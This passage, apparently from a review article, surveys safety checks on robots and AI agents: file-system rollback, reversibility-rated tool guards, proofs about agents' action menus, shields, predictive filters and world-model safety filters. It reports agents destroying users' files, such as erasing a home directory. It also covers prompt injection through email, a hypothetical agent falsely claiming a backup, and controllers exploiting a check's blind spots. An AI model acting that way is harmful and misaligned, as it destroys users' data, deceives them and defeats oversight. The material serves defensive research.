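In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so that the agent can undo changes. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them.

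Predicting what a command will do is more reliable than judging it by its wording. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" stands for that directory in the shell. A filter that blocks the usual delete command does not help much, since an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python.

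An undo also has to cover everything that changed. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring files but not the memory of running programs leaves the two inconsistent, so a program may keep using file contents that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) notes that a rewind does not undo network requests or calls to outside services. In the incidents Zhong and colleagues collected where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the losses were permanent, including leaked passwords, which a backup cannot make secret again.

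A guard can be stricter about actions that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. In recorded runs, they could trace 29 successful attacks to a specific action. A guard based on the ratings required approval for that action in all 29 attacks, while a simpler guard that only separated reading from writing did so in 18. The ratings added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

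Other difficulties with language-model agents have no close parallel in the laboratory robot experiments. Winfield's robot chose among 30 points, whereas a single shell command can run any program. Harm can also build up through ordinary steps. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to the workspace. Only the last step exposes the file, and it looks routine unless the guard has kept track of the first two.

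Formal rules about sequences can describe such cases, but *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a monitor also needs a trustworthy history of where each piece of information came from. Without that history, the monitor may mistake an instruction in a stranger's email for one from the user. Broad rules also cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which generic rules flagged about 70 per cent of attacks but also 29 per cent of harmless runs.

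People are the hardest part to model. A sandbox can show that an email would reach the accounts department, but not whether the accountant who reads it would pay.

### Proving what the surrounding software allows

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the software that carries out the agent's actions, rather than predicting outcomes. Their only assumption about the agent is that it must choose from a fixed menu of action types. The proof allows the agent to return any action on the menu at any time, so the result holds even if the model is confused, hostile or extremely capable.

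The proof is by induction. It shows that the software starts in a state that satisfies the rules and that, from any such state and for any action on the menu, the software either carries out a permitted effect or rejects the action, and ends in a state that still satisfies the rules. Therefore, no sequence of actions, however long, can break the rules.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four action types. They proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The proof checker took one to three seconds for each path through the program.

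If the menu of actions includes no way to delete anything, no agent can delete the folder's contents, and nobody has to predict what a deletion would do. If the menu allows deletions inside one directory, the agent can delete anything there, including the figures for the monthly report. A menu that includes a general shell command guarantees very little, because the agent can use the shell to delete files.

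The guarantee also requires every outside effect to pass through the menu. An approved build tool that runs a malicious script could delete the folder without going through the menu, so Moon and Varshney also recommend a sandbox. The rules can be faulty too. Language models wrote the formal specifications, and in one experiment a rule about approved tools applied to a list that was always empty, so the rule was true whatever the agent did. It passed all three of the researchers' quality tests, while nothing restricted which documents the agent could read.

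Even a correct proof can cover only harms that someone can define in terms of actions, their arguments and the recorded state of the system. It can cover a rule such as "delete only inside this directory", but it can cover "delete only what the user no longer needs" only if the system records what she needs. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because these depend on what the agent's words mean. For example, an agent with no power to delete could still send the user a permitted message falsely saying that it had backed up a folder. She might then delete the folder herself, even though the agent had broken none of the rules in the proof.

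## One scene run through every design

In the hole scene, the consequence engine scored four actions and chose the one least dangerous to the person, which was to move ahead and to the right and bump into her. The other designs produce different results in the same scene, even with the same predictions.

Suppose the robot can reach her only if it leaves now. The timing matters because a shield or filter lets a controller continue until its next action would remove the last safe option. The consequence engine simulates each action for ten seconds, and the robot sets off as soon as the engine predicts a fall.

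### A shield with one rule, then two

A shield with the rule **G** ¬collision, meaning the robot never collides with a person, forbids going ahead right because that causes a collision. It allows the other three actions, including the one that takes the robot into the hole. An engineer would probably add a rule that the robot stays out of the hole. The shield would then allow only going left and standing still, and the person would fall into the hole in both cases.

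The collision in this scene may never happen. Winfield (2025) said in a talk that the score of 4 stood for simple obstacle avoidance, with no contact. But a shield is built for the worst response its abstraction allows, so it still forbids the move unless people in the abstraction always turn aside in time.

The engineer could relax the rule to forbid only fast contact. The shield would then allow the rescue, but it would also allow going left and standing still, and the controller would choose whichever suited its errand. To get a rescue, the engineer needs a rule about the person's fate, such as **G** ¬(person in hole). These are the verdicts if a bump is certain to stop her:

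| Rule | Ahead left | Ahead | Ahead right | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision with a person | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No person falls in | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Both | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

With the second rule alone, the shield forces a rescue by forbidding every other action, much as the *Seaquest* shield made the submarine surface for air. But if the abstraction lets her step around the robot after the bump, she can reach the hole whatever the robot does. Going right is then unsafe too, and no safe action is left for the shield to allow.

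Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always offers at least one action, provided the system starts in the safe set. If people near an open hole can walk anywhere in the abstraction, one robot can seldom guarantee that nobody falls in. Computing the shield would reveal this before the robot set off, which is useful but doesn't help her.

Three changes would restore the rescue:

- The engineer can assume that anyone the robot blocks will stop. The shield then finds the right-hand move, but its guarantee covers only people who behave that way.
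- The engineer can rank the rules, as in the rulebook that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars. If falling ranks above colliding, the robot breaks the lesser rule.
- The engineer can use the probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues, which compares each action with the best one available. Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance of falling if the robot goes right and a 99 per cent chance otherwise. With *δ* = 0.5, the shield allows risks up to twice the lowest, or 20 per cent, so only the rescue remains.

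The last of these shields behaves much like the consequence engine. If the robot is too late to prevent her fall, all four actions carry the same risk and the shield allows them all. In that case, the engine's rule also treats her as equally safe under every action, but it then protects the robot.

### A filter that approves the stop

The predictive filter in the earlier braking example tracked only the robot's speed and its distance from the hole. If the controller proposes to go straight ahead, the filter brakes just in time to stop the robot at the edge. Because the filter doesn't track the person, every plan meets every constraint even though the person falls into the hole.

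A better controller might propose the rescue itself. But if the engineer has set the filter to avoid contact with people, the filter picks the input closest to the proposed one that avoids the person and still leaves the robot a way to stop. That input would slow the robot down or steer it away, preventing the rescue.

To restore it, the engineer can add the person's position to the state and require that she stay out of the hole, but must also permit a gentle bump. Standing still then no longer counts as a safe ending while she is walking towards the edge, and the optimiser might find an interception that nobody had programmed.

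The proof is harder to extend to her. The margin for model error in Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear filter assumes that some controller could bring the whole system back towards its planned path after a small disturbance. The robot can correct its own course this way, but not hers. The filter may also reject the rescue as too uncertain, because its outcome depends on how a stranger reacts to a bump.

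A simpler option is to change the backup policy from "brake" to "step into her path". Suppose she is three seconds from the edge, the robot needs two seconds to reach her path, and the controller wants to stand still. Model predictive shielding checks every half second whether the backup would still work after another half second of waiting:

1. At the start, waiting would leave 2.5 seconds, so the filter allows it.
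2. After half a second, waiting again would leave exactly 2 seconds, so the filter allows it.
3. After one second, waiting again would leave 1.5 seconds, which is too short. The backup takes over and the robot sets off with no time to spare.

The filter has the same structure as before, but the robot now rescues her. All three filters in the review by Kim and colleagues take the backup policy as given, so the engineer who writes that policy has already decided whether the robot will help anyone.

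### Harm compared with what?

A rule that limits the probability of harm can also fail, even though it is about what happens to people rather than what the robot does. Suppose again that the person's risk is 10 per cent if the robot goes right and 99 per cent under the other three actions, and that the limit is 1 per cent. A guardrail that compares each risk with the limit blocks all four actions. If its default is to withhold the action, the robot stands still, which leaves the person at a 99 per cent risk when going right would have reduced it to 10 per cent.

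LawZero's version compares the risk of harm if the robot acts with the risk if it does nothing. Going right lowers the log-odds of harm from about 4.6 to −2.2, so the guardrail allows it. The guardrail also always allows standing still, because doing nothing is the baseline for the comparison. Like the sample specification in ARIA's original plan, it permits the robot to rescue her but doesn't require it.

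A different definition, in an appendix by Dalrymple and colleagues, can make the rescue compulsory. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility, meaning what would be normal in the situation. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse than the default.
- Some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

The engine's danger scores can be converted into utilities for the person, with 1 for being safe, 0.6 for a bump and 0 for a fall. Suppose the default is 1, because pedestrians normally cross a floor unhurt. If the robot stands still, she gets 0, which is below the default and worse than the 0.6 she would have got if it had gone right. Standing still therefore causes harm, and so do going left and going straight ahead. Going right also leaves her below the default, at 0.6, but no other action would have been better for her,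 so the bump is not harm under this definition. A rule against causing harm would allow the robot only to go right and rescue her.

The default could instead be what she would get if the robot did nothing, which is 0. No outcome can be worse than that, so none of the four actions causes harm and the rule allows them all. This changes the verdict on standing still, even though the predictions are the same.

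The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. If the robot had a loudspeaker and a shout would have stopped her, the bump would count as harm when the default is 1, because a better action was available.

### Doing nothing as an action

The consequence engine produces the rescue because it simulates and scores standing still like any other move, and because it ranks the results, so it can choose an action even when every option is bad. Scoring standing still reflects the part of Asimov's first law that forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction.

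Neither feature requires a simulator. In the corridor with the rolling cart, the shield counted staying put as a move and sometimes forbade it. A simulator also doesn't guarantee that a robot ranks its options. The simplest version of Winfield's engine, described in Robohub's *Ethical robots*, only blocks unsafe actions. The article also reports that "bad" could mean whatever a safety standard such as ISO 13482 does not allow. With such a pass-or-fail rule, the consequence engine could forbid the rescue, as a shield can.

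Most shields and filters veto actions, so they need an acceptable alternative. A shield needs to start in the safe set, a predictive filter needs a first plan that ends safely, and a guardrail needs a harmless fallback, which for many machines is to stop.

Stopping is harmless for an AI system when the situation stays acceptable while it waits. An agent that pauses before deleting a folder leaves the folder where it was. A DNA synthesiser that rejects a sequence has made nothing dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that only adds proved statements to a mathematical library, where rejecting a proof does little more than delay the work.

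The assumption that stopping is safe fails when something is already in motion, such as a self-driving car, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues include a backup system in their design. A power grid needs one too. Stopping software partway through a task can also do harm. If an agent is moving customer records and a guard stops it after it has deleted the old copy but before it has written the new one, the records are lost.

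Stopping can also fail because someone is relying on the system. A household robot that freezes while carrying medicine to a patient may do more damage than one that bumps a door frame. If someone asks a chatbot what to do about a choking child, withholding the answer is like standing still beside the hole. An attacker may even want the system to stop. If a harmless-looking file can make a guard shut down a cyberdefence agent, the attacker doesn't need to defeat the agent.

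Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes verification easier because it has to cover a shorter period. But the system must then be able to stop safely whenever an approval runs out.

There is still a good argument for a veto. A robot that counts inaction as harm has to intervene based on a prediction. If it wrongly predicts that a bystander will fall, it may drive into someone who was safe, whereas a robot that only brakes would have left her alone. A powerful AI system that treated every preventable harm as its own doing would have reasons to interfere almost everywhere. Designers may reasonably prefer a system that sometimes fails to help, provided they have checked what happens when it stops.

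### The designs side by side

| Design | Source of the model | Futures considered | Specification | Strength of guarantee | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | A simulator written by hand | One for each action | Danger scores and an order of priority | Proof that it follows its priorities, in the 2015 version; none that its predictions are right | None; it takes the least bad action |
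| Shield | A finite abstraction, sometimes with measured probabilities | Every response the abstraction allows | A temporal-logic rule | Proof that the system keeps the rule, if the abstraction is right and the start is safe | Any action that stays in the safe set |
| Predictive filter | Equations of motion, often fitted to data | One planned path, with a margin for error | Limits on states and inputs | Proof, often to a chosen probability, if the error bound holds and a first plan exists | A stored plan that ends in a safe set |
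| Guaranteed-safe AI | Experts and AI systems, with human audits | A set of probability distributions | A formal property and a limit on risk | A bound on risk, relative to the model | A separate trusted controller |
| Bayesian guardrail | Many theories, weighted by data | A probability of harm under each theory | A threshold for harm | A bound on risk, if the true theory is on the list | Withhold the action |
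| Language-model guard, such as SafePred | A language model | A short-term and a long-term prediction in words | Written policies | None; only test results | Ask for a new plan |

The guarantees are stronger where engineers can describe the system's surroundings completely, which they can seldom do near people. Apart from the language-model guard, the consequence engine has the weakest guarantee about outcomes, but it can still choose an action when none is safe.

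### Descent or resemblance

The founding papers on shields for reinforcement learning, predictive safety filters and guaranteed-safe AI do not support the idea that these designs derive from Winfield's earlier robots. None of the three cites the Bristol work, and each names other sources.

Alshiekh and colleagues credit the shield to Bloem and colleagues, who in 2015 proposed attaching one to a system to enforce safety rules while the system runs. The method for computing a shield comes from research on building programs automatically from logical specifications.

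Wabersich and Zeilinger build on a 2011 framework by Gillula and Tomlin that computes a safe set and a safe policy, and lets the policy override a learning system to keep it inside the set. The framework is three years older than the e-puck experiments.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out to describe what several existing proposals had in common. Four of them had noticed at the Bletchley summit on AI safety that their research plans were similar. The group does not claim that the three-part structure is new, and suggests that the first system with it was arguably the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon described in 1961.

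The Bristol group's design drew instead on Dennett's account of creatures that test actions internally. Winfield and colleagues also cite work on machine ethics and on football-playing robots that model themselves.

Control engineers had an older arrangement with much the same structure, called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could install new control software on a running machine without risking an accident if the software had a bug. It has three parts:

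- A complex controller performs well but is too complicated to verify fully.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly.
- A switch monitors the machine's state. It lets the complex controller run while the simple one could still recover, and hands over before the machine leaves that region.

Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. The plane's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747.

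In the terms used for the later designs, the complex controller is the task controller, the simple one is the backup policy, and the recovery region is a safe set. Model predictive shielding works much the same way, but it simulates the recovery as the machine runs instead of using a region computed beforehand. A Simplex robot with a braking controller would also stop at the edge of the hole while the person fell in.

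None of the three founding papers cites Simplex either. Missing citations cannot rule out indirect influence, since ideas also spread through textbooks and conversation. But on this evidence, the later designs share a structure with the Bristol robots without being descended from them. Winfield's robots are precursors because they predicted the results of actions and checked them before moving, several years before most of the later designs appeared. Earlier machines already had safety checks that could overrule a controller. The more distinctive contribution of Winfield's robots was to score the harm that would follow if the robot did nothing, which most of the later designs leave out unless an engineer writes it into the specification.

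## When the world model is wrong

Every design compared above relies on a world model, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build an adequate one for complicated settings. Even on a laboratory floor, predictions increasingly differ from what happens, and Blum measured this drift for the corridor experiment.

### Measuring the corridor robots' errors

Blum let six e-pucks drive around the arena for 489 seconds, going straight and turning away from obstacles, while the motion-capture system recorded their paths. The simulator predicted each robot's movement over a range of look-ahead times. Blum compared the predictions with the real paths and divided each error by the distance the robot had travelled.

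The median error per metre travelled grew linearly with the look-ahead time, except at very short look-aheads, where dividing by the distance travelled distorts the figures. Doubling the look-ahead therefore more than doubled the error in centimetres.

According to *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, most of this error probably came from the equipment setup, not the simulator. The marker plate that defines the motion-capture coordinates was placed by hand, which left the coordinate system rotated by about 3 degrees. The simulator used the same coordinates, so its walls were at a slight angle to the real ones. Over half the length of the arena, 3 degrees produces an offset of about 6 centimetres, more than a quarter of the distance the robot had to keep from the others.

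The robot could still steer by these predictions because the engine restarted from new measurements twice a second, so its predictions improved as another robot came closer. But the measurements corrected only the robots' positions, not those of the simulated walls.

These conditions were very favourable. The tracking was almost free of noise, and the simulator ran the same control code as the robots whose movements it predicted. Even so, the simulator's virtual infrared sensors probably responded too weakly, and simulated robots sometimes got stuck on walls. This spoiled 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation-only runs, and Blum left the spoiled runs out of the results.

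The remaining simulated runs give a rough idea of how much model error increases the danger. In these runs, the engine made its predictions with the same simulator that moved the robots, so it had almost no model error, and its robot spent 0.3 per cent of the time in danger. With real robots, the figure was 2 per cent.

### Small errors over many steps

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long run. Suppose a world model that has been right so far has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at the next step. The chance that it stays right for 1,000 steps is then at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At two predictions per second, 1,000 steps take just over eight minutes. To be 99 per cent sure that the model stays right for that long, the chance of error per step would have to be no more than about one in 100,000.

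The 37 per cent is a minimum, and a robot may well do better, since many prediction errors hurt nobody. But the figure shows why a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can be a poor basis for a guarantee that covers a whole working day.

### Learning the world model from camera images

For the corridor, Blum took an existing simulator and wrote the models of the robots and the arena by hand, which would be very hard to do for sweets sliding out of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced a latent safety filter for such tasks. It learns its world model from camera images and recorded actions, and it has four learned parts:

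- An encoder compresses the current images into a list of numbers called the latent state, *z*.
- A transition model takes *z* and an action *a*, and predicts the next latent state, *ẑ*′.
- A classifier, *ℓ*(*z*), gives a positive number if the scene looks acceptable and a negative one if a failure is visible, such as sweets on the table.
- A value function, *V*(*z*), says how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

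The value function should satisfy

*V*(*z*) = min { *ℓ*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*ẑ*′) }.

The right-hand side is the lower of the present score and the value of the state that the best available action leads to. If *V*(*z*) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, so the states with positive values form the safe set.

The braking robot from the first section shows how *V* differs from *ℓ*. It was 40 centimetres from the hole and needed 50 to stop. If *ℓ* is the distance to the edge in metres, then *ℓ* is 0.4. Even the best action takes the robot 10 centimetres past the edge, so *V* is −0.1.

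A latent state may contain thousands of numbers, so nobody can fill in a table of values. A neural network learns *V* by trial and error on futures that the transition model predicts, which means the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets. For this training, Nakamura and colleagues use a slightly different equation,

*V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*) *ℓ*(*z*) + *γ* min { *ℓ*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*ẑ*′) },

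where *γ* is a number just below 1 that ensures the equation has a single solution. Once the robot is running, the filter passes a proposed action if the predicted next state has a value above a threshold. Otherwise, a safety policy learned along with *V* takes over.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but *V* was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. In a test with a real arm and a bag of sweets, the filter reduced runs with a spill by 64 per cent when it supervised a badly trained controller.

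Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly trained value function would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. They tested this by training a world model for a simulated car on data in which the car never turned right. The filter then judged failure unavoidable wherever the car could escape only by turning right. This error makes the filter refuse safe actions, but gaps in the data can also make it miss hazards, for example if the model has never seen a wet floor.

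Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, point out that the encoder and the transition model can fail separately, and that later stages amplify an early mistake. If the encoder represents the hole as a dark rug, every later prediction will be about a robot driving over a rug. *MEND* (2026) proposes a repair for models that divide the scene into patches. The method looks for suspicious patches in a prediction and adjusts only those, or logs the prediction so engineers can retrain the model later.

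### Models that agree and are wrong

A common way to detect an unreliable prediction is to train several models and see whether they agree. Their predictions should differ in unfamiliar situations, because the training data did not determine what they learned about them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a filter that intervenes when the disagreement exceeds a threshold or when the safety value is low.

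Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement between predictors is a reliable warning of prediction error in a widely used type of latent world model. They trained five predictors for each of four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and predicted 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting points. They then ran the same actions in the simulator to measure the error.

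The error grew as the predictions went further ahead, but the disagreement among the five predictors did not. From unfamiliar starting points, the disagreement began high and soon fell to the level for familiar ones. Berger and colleagues suggest that the predicted states drift back towards situations common in the training data, where all five predictors agree. On an unfamiliar floor, for example, the model might predict a few odd steps and then normal running, whatever the robot was actually doing.

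The predictions also overestimated reward, probably because the controller was often doing well in the common situations. Berger and colleagues call the drift an observation, not a definitive finding. The warning worked better in a model that predicted a simulated body's movements directly, without images, because long predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

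### Turning past errors into a margin

A robot can also compare its predictions with what it observes a moment later. Conformal calibration uses a record of the prediction errors to set a safety margin, and it does not require knowledge of how the model works.

Suppose the robot has recorded 99 prediction errors, each the distance between where it predicted a person would be and where she was. It sorts them from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 4 centimetres. If the next error arises under the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it is at most 4 centimetres. The robot can therefore use 4 centimetres as a safety margin around the person's predicted position.

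The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if the floor has just become wet, because the next error will probably be larger than the earlier ones.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with changing conditions by adjusting the margin after every prediction:

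*α*₍ₜ₊₁₎ = *α*ₜ + *λ*(*α* − errₜ).

Here *α* is the share of predictions that the designer allows to fall outside the margin, and *α*ₜ is the share used to set the margin at step *t*. The term errₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the margin and 0 otherwise. The step size *λ* controls how fast the margin adapts.

With *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05, an error outside the margin lowers *α*ₜ by 0.04, which widens the margin. An error inside it raises *α*ₜ by 0.01, which lets the margin shrink. One error outside therefore balances four inside, so in the long run about one in five falls outside. If *α*ₜ drops below zero, the margin becomes unlimited and the next error cannot fall outside it, so this long-run rate holds however the conditions change.

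Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices. A margin with a fixed *α* failed to cover Fannie Mae's price swings during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive margin's coverage stayed close to its target.

For a robot, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With these settings, the share of misses over *T* steps is within 17/*T* of the target. That share could be as high as 37 per cent over 100 steps and about 22 per cent over 1,000. The guarantee also does not limit when the misses occur, so they could all come as the robot approaches the hole.

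Calibration also covers only the quantity that was calibrated. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show a robot a picture of an outcome to avoid. It calibrates how similar a scene must be to the picture to count as a failure, but then applies the same threshold to the value function. The calibration does not cover the value function's errors, which the researchers assume are small.

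### A slippery road

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the adaptive method to make a latent safety filter more cautious when its predictions have been poor. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder produces from the new images. Recent distances determine a radius *q*. The filter then evaluates a proposed action by

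*V̄*(*ẑ*′) = the lowest *V*(*z*) for any *z* within distance *q* of *ẑ*′.

If the predictions have been accurate, *q* is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary one. After large errors, it searches a wider region for a bad outcome and blocks more actions. The radius has an upper limit, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any possible scene. The filter starts at this limit because it has no record of errors yet.

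They tested this first on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. Its world model came from 1,500 drives on a normal surface, but the test included a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as far per step as the model predicted. Four filters drove the same course:

| Filter | What makes it more cautious | What happened on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original latent filter | Nothing | The car crashed |
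| UNISafe | Disagreement among several models | Disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed |
| ACoFi | Inconsistent safety values | The warning stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed |
| Cao and Bansal's filter | The gap between predicted and observed states | The gap rose sharply, and the car steered away in time |

UNISafe failed because its models were, in Cao and Bansal's phrase, "confidently wrong". They had all learned from the same drives on a normal surface, so their predictions agreed on the slippery patch too. A map of their disagreement across the course showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the road.

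*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduces ACoFi. After each step, ACoFi compares the safety value it gave an action with a value recalculated from the next state, and raises its threshold if the first value overestimated safety. In the paper's own two simulated tasks, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. On the slippery patch, however, both values came from a network trained on the wrong model, and the recalculated value even indicated that the car was getting safer.

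Cao and Bansal's signal works because it includes a new observation at every step, but it still depends on the encoder. If the encoder gives a hole and a dark rug the same latent state, the prediction will match the observation until the robot falls into the hole.

### A vase and a tomato

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the others.

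Cao and Bansal then made the model worse in two ways, by changing the length of time each predicted step covered and by feeding it camera images up to four steps old. Their filter still completed the most tasks, with far fewer failures than the original filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often classed the scene as unfamiliar, intervened repeatedly and left the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before these changes, partly because the main controller had never learned to resume after an interruption.

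On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The world model came from 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. The researchers replayed 120 recorded attempts, half successful and half failed, with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total. The recordings covered three conditions:

- Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented a substantial number of the failures.
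- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented very few failures. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter prevented many.
- When the images were ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's.

UNISafe probably treated the stale images as normal because each one resembled the training data. But the images no longer matched the arm's movements, so the predictions were repeatedly wrong. Replaying recorded commands made the comparison repeatable, but it also hid UNISafe's main weakness, because a recording continues after an intervention and cannot stall as the simulated arm did.

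With the extra search, each step took about 40 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. This was fast enough for the arm, which ran at 15 steps a second and so allowed 67 milliseconds per step. It would be too slow for a machine that needed 30 decisions a second.

Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the tomato task, there is at least a 75 per cent probability that this happens in at most 45 per cent of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks over time. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. This may be false once the filter starts intervening, because the calibration runs may contain no recoveries. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

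They also point out that the filter is reactive, so it becomes more cautious only after a prediction has failed. The car had some road left between the start of the slippery patch and the obstacle. If the only wet part of a floor is the last half metre before a hole, the robot may detect its error too late to stop.

### Preparing for the worst plausible future

A filter can avoid this delay if it is trained in advance to expect worse outcomes than the world model predicts. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, trained a filter against a second network that changes the predicted next state to make failure more likely. The value function then has to identify actions that stay safe despite those changes, much as the shields in the corridor example assumed the cart's worst move.

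It is hard to limit the opponent to things that could happen. Seo and Bajcsy require the opponent's predictions to stay close to the world model's own and to resemble states from the training data. They set both limits by conformal calibration on separate runs.

A simulated car that received random sideways and forward pushes shows why the limits matter. Seo and Bajcsy could calculate the correct answer for every position and compare it with what the filters learned:

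| How far the opponent may depart from the model | Unsafe positions missed | Safe positions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the calibrated distance | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| The calibrated distance | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated distance | 0.7% | 73.3% |

They also simulated an arm that had to slide one block onto another while the blocks' weight and friction varied. One controller failed in 54 per cent of runs, both on its own and with an ordinary latent filter, but in 19 per cent with the new filter. In another test, a real arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. They used different kinds of tape on the spatula to change its grip. The new filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

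The opponent can only draw on what the world model has learned to represent. If the training data include no slippery spatulas, the opponent may never produce the slide that sends the egg onto the table. Seo and Bajcsy therefore stress the need for varied data that include failures and rare events. The filter also uses penalties to enforce limits on the opponent, so the opponent can sometimes exceed those limits and produce impossible futures.

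### Searching for the check's mistakes

Most of these results measure how a filter handles ordinary proposals from a trained controller, a person or a recording, which were not chosen to exploit the filter's errors. A controller that tries many options can find actions that the filter wrongly approves, even if nobody intends it to.

As with the agent that worried Bengio, repeated attempts make it more likely that a hazardous action will get past the check. If the check misses 1 per cent of hazards and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 hazardous proposals gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If all 100 proposals are identical, the check catches either all or none of them, so the chance stays at 1 per cent.

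A world model's errors do more harm when the controller searches for the best option. Suppose a controller considers 10,000 routes past the hole, and 100 of them would take the robot over the edge. The check blocks 99 of these and wrongly approves one, along with all 9,900 safe routes. If the controller picked an approved route at random, the robot would fall in about once in 10,000 trips. But suppose the missed route is also the shortest, because it cuts across the corner of the hole. A controller that always takes the shortest approved route will then send the robot into the hole on every trip, even though the check misses only 1 per cent of hazards, as its designers measured.

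High scores and missed hazards often go together, because when a model leaves out a danger, a risky shortcut looks both safe and quick. A controller that searches harder is more likely to find such a shortcut.

Seo and Bajcsy provide some direct evidence. In their experiment, a controller proposed eight short action sequences for the egg, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted result. When the ordinary world model made the predictions, this worked no better than using the controller alone, because the model predicted good results for risky actions. When the predictions assumed the worst plausible outcome, the success rate rose from 35 to 70 per cent. They ran only 20 trials of each method, so the exact figures are uncertain.

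In another test, they reversed the opponent's aim, so that it searched for futures in which a simulated car stayed safe. With the calibrated limits, the filter missed 5.9 per cent of unsafe positions. Without the requirement that predicted states resemble the training data, it missed 31.8 per cent, because the search found impossible futures in which the car escaped. The search chose among futures rather than actions, so it is only indirect evidence about a controller, but it shows how readily an optimiser can exploit errors in a learned model.

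Conformal guarantees weaken for the same reason. The calibration errors come from ordinary runs, but a search picks unusual actions, so the next error is no longer exchangeable with the earlier ones. Seo and Bajcsy warn that even their own opponent may weaken the guarantee by moving predictions away from the calibration data.

Designers can reduce the problem by measuring the miss rate on the actions that the searching controller chooses, and measuring it again whenever the controller improves. They can also limit how many options the controller may try, though this reduces performance somewhat.

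If a shield's abstraction is correct and its proof covers every action, the shield misses no hazards, however hard the controller searches. But if the abstraction omits a possibility, such as a cart rolling two squares in one turn, the shield will approve some moves that can end in a collision. A controller that picks routes at random may seldom make those moves, while one that searches for the quickest route may make them on every trip.

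## When the check refuses too much

Making a check stricter can reduce missed hazards, but it also blocks more safe actions. The corridor robot already took 61 per cent longer with its consequence engine than without it, and some checks are so cautious that the robot stops moving. This can happen because the check looks too far ahead, guards against too many possibilities at once, or represents the world in a way that doesn't separate safe situations from dangerous ones.

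### Looking too far ahead

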